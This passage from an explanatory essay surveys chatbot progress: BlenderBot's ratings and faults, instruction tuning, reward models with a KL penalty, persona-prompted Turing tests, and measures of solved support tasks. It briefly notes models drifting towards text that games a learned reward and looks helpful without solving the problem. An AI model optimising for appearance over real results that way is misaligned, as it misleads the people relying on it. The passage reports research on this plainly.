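Facebook's BlenderBot, another Transformer encoder-decoder, allows a better comparison of the ingredients. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, 2020) trained versions with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion weights on Reddit, using 1.5 billion comments for the two larger ones. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the models on four much smaller sets of conversations in which paid workers showed personality, knowledge, empathy or a mixture of these. They also required replies to be at least 20 tokens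 long.

Judges read a BlenderBot conversation alongside either a published Meena conversation or one between two people, then chose the speaker they would rather talk to for a long time.

| Version of BlenderBot | Preferred to Meena | Preferred to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion weights, Reddit only | 53% | 36% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, no minimum length | 50% | 21% |
| 90 million, fine-tuned, minimum length | 61% | 42% |
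| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, minimum length | 75% | 49% |
| 9.4 billion, fine-tuned, minimum length | 67% | 45% |

In comparisons with Meena, a fine-tuned model with 90 million weights did better than a model thirty times its size that had trained only on Reddit. The 90-million-weight model has fewer than half as many weights as the output layer alone of Vinyals and Le's subtitle model, so too few weights can't have been the main problem in 2015. The 9.4-billion-weight version had lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion-weight one (12.2 against 13.3 on Reddit), but judges who compared the two directly chose the smaller one 56% of the time.

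Fine-tuning also made the replies less offensive. In conversations from Persona-Chat, an automatic classifier flagged 12.1% of the 90-million-parameter model's replies as offensive when it was trained only on Reddit, and 1.6% after fine-tuning.

Two of the strongest chatbots of 2020 used the encoder-decoder design, so it was evidently not the obstacle. It is harder to tell how much the change from LSTMs to Transformers contributed, because none of these teams trained a 2015-style network on the same data.

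### What BlenderBot still got wrong

The 49% against people looks like a near tie. Roller and colleagues warn that it greatly overstates how close they were to solving open conversation, because the test chats were short and covered only shallow topics. They list these faults:

- **Stock phrases.** In 100 conversations, the 2.7-billion model wrote "do you have" 110 times, while people wrote it 6 times in the same number of turns.
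- **Copying the user.** If the user had a dog, the model tended to have one too, and to love walking it.
- **Contradiction and forgetting.** The model sometimes asked what pets the user had after the user had mentioned a dog. Contradictions were rarer in the larger models.
- **Invented facts.** Asked about Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher, it described an Italian football player.
- **Short memory.** It could read only the last 128 tokens, or about seven turns at the average length in these chats.
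- **Shallow understanding.** It could describe Harvard and horses but not explain a pun that connected them with hay.

Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Unlikelihood training cut uses of "do you have" from 110 to 60 and made the model seem more human, but judges were no more interested in talking to it. A version that looked up facts in Wikipedia identified Zaremba correctly but did worse than the plain model overall. The researchers think the chats seldom needed such facts and the model sometimes used them wrongly.

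### Changing the objective

All these models learned mainly by maximum likelihood. Vinyals and Le had called this the wrong objective because people talk to achieve something. Developers of later language models kept it for the first and largest stage of training, then added more stages.

Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses, many written by people for this purpose. The loss is the same, but the model learns to imitate different behaviour. People paid to write helpful answers seldom dodge a question, as a film character may. BlenderBot's fine-tuning on workers' conversations worked similarly.

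Learning from human ratings changes the objective itself. The model writes several replies to a message and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each reply a score r so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp( r(B) − r(A) ))

Suppose that a customer's browser keeps crashing. If a reply asking for the error message scores 2 and "I don't know" scores 0, the predicted preference for the first is 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the dialogue model to raise the average of

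r(reply) − β × log( p(reply | message) now / p(reply | message) before )

The second term penalises replies that have become much more probable than they were before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the model could drift towards odd text that happens to score well, the weakness that Sai and colleagues found in ADEM. A good reply can now earn a high score even if it appears in no recorded conversation. In 2016, Li, Monroe and colleagues had wanted rewards from people but had only a hand-written formula.

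Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested the combination of better examples and a better objective in 2022. Raters preferred the responses of their model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights but only the ordinary training. On that test, the two changes together improved ratings more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

Models trained on ratings still aren't optimized for the objective that Vinyals and Le described, because a rater judges whether a response looks helpful, which may differ from whether it solved the problem. These models also give similar answers to open-ended questions, lose track of tasks spread over several messages and drift from an assigned persona.

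### Personality and the Turing test

Vinyals and Le thought their model would struggle to pass the Turing test because it lacked a coherent personality. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a controlled Turing test with 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The interrogators were students at the University of California San Diego and paid online participants.

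In some games, a prompt instructed GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1-405B to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| System | Interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, the 1966 program | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

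A score of 50% means interrogators could not tell the system from a person. When GPT-4.5 used the persona, they picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. The published version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports that three systems scored at least 50%. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the researchers also ran a replication with 15-minute conversations.

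Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its score without changing its weights, so Vinyals and Le were right that character matters. But the unprompted models probably didn't lack coherence. Without a role, a current model already has the fairly steady character of a polite and knowledgeable assistant, which interrogators can recognise. Bergen says that the models succeeded by making mistakes as people do. Interrogators also have little chance in a five-minute chat to catch a contradiction, such as a model claiming to be a lawyer and then a doctor.

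People did better in other tests. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model playing a character. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when it was a bot. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group chats told models from humans with 72% accuracy, although every model had its own personality prompt. The models' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, which may have made them easier to identify.

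### Measuring solved problems

Vinyals and Le never measured how many problems their help-desk model solved. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond later measured this for a different kind of system, an assistant that suggests replies to human support agents. The agents provided technical support to businesses and could use or ignore each suggestion.

The study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting for it. This controls for changes that affect everyone, such as a month with easier problems, but it is weaker than a randomised experiment because the agents who got the assistant early may have differed from the rest.

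*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with access to the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most skilled gained little. Customers' messages also became more positive, and fewer agents quit.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) interprets the pattern as evidence that the assistant spreads the best agents' practices to the others. Its own field experiment at Alibaba found signs that such a tool can disrupt the work of top performers.

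These results concern people working with a model, so they don't show how well the model would do alone, without an agent who can discard bad suggestions before they reach the customer.

In 2025 Victor Barres and colleagues at the software company Sierra published τ²-Bench, a test of models working alone. In its telecom part, a simulated customer has a phone with a fault, such as no mobile data. The model can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer can change the phone's settings, so the model has to give instructions and interpret what the customer reports. At the end, a program checks whether the phone works, so a model that is polite but doesn't fix the fault fails.

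No model in the first tests solved more than 49% of the telecom tasks. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 96.7%. The simulated customers' problems come from a fixed list of faults, and they follow instructions more reliably than many real customers, so a company can't expect the same rate on its own help desk.
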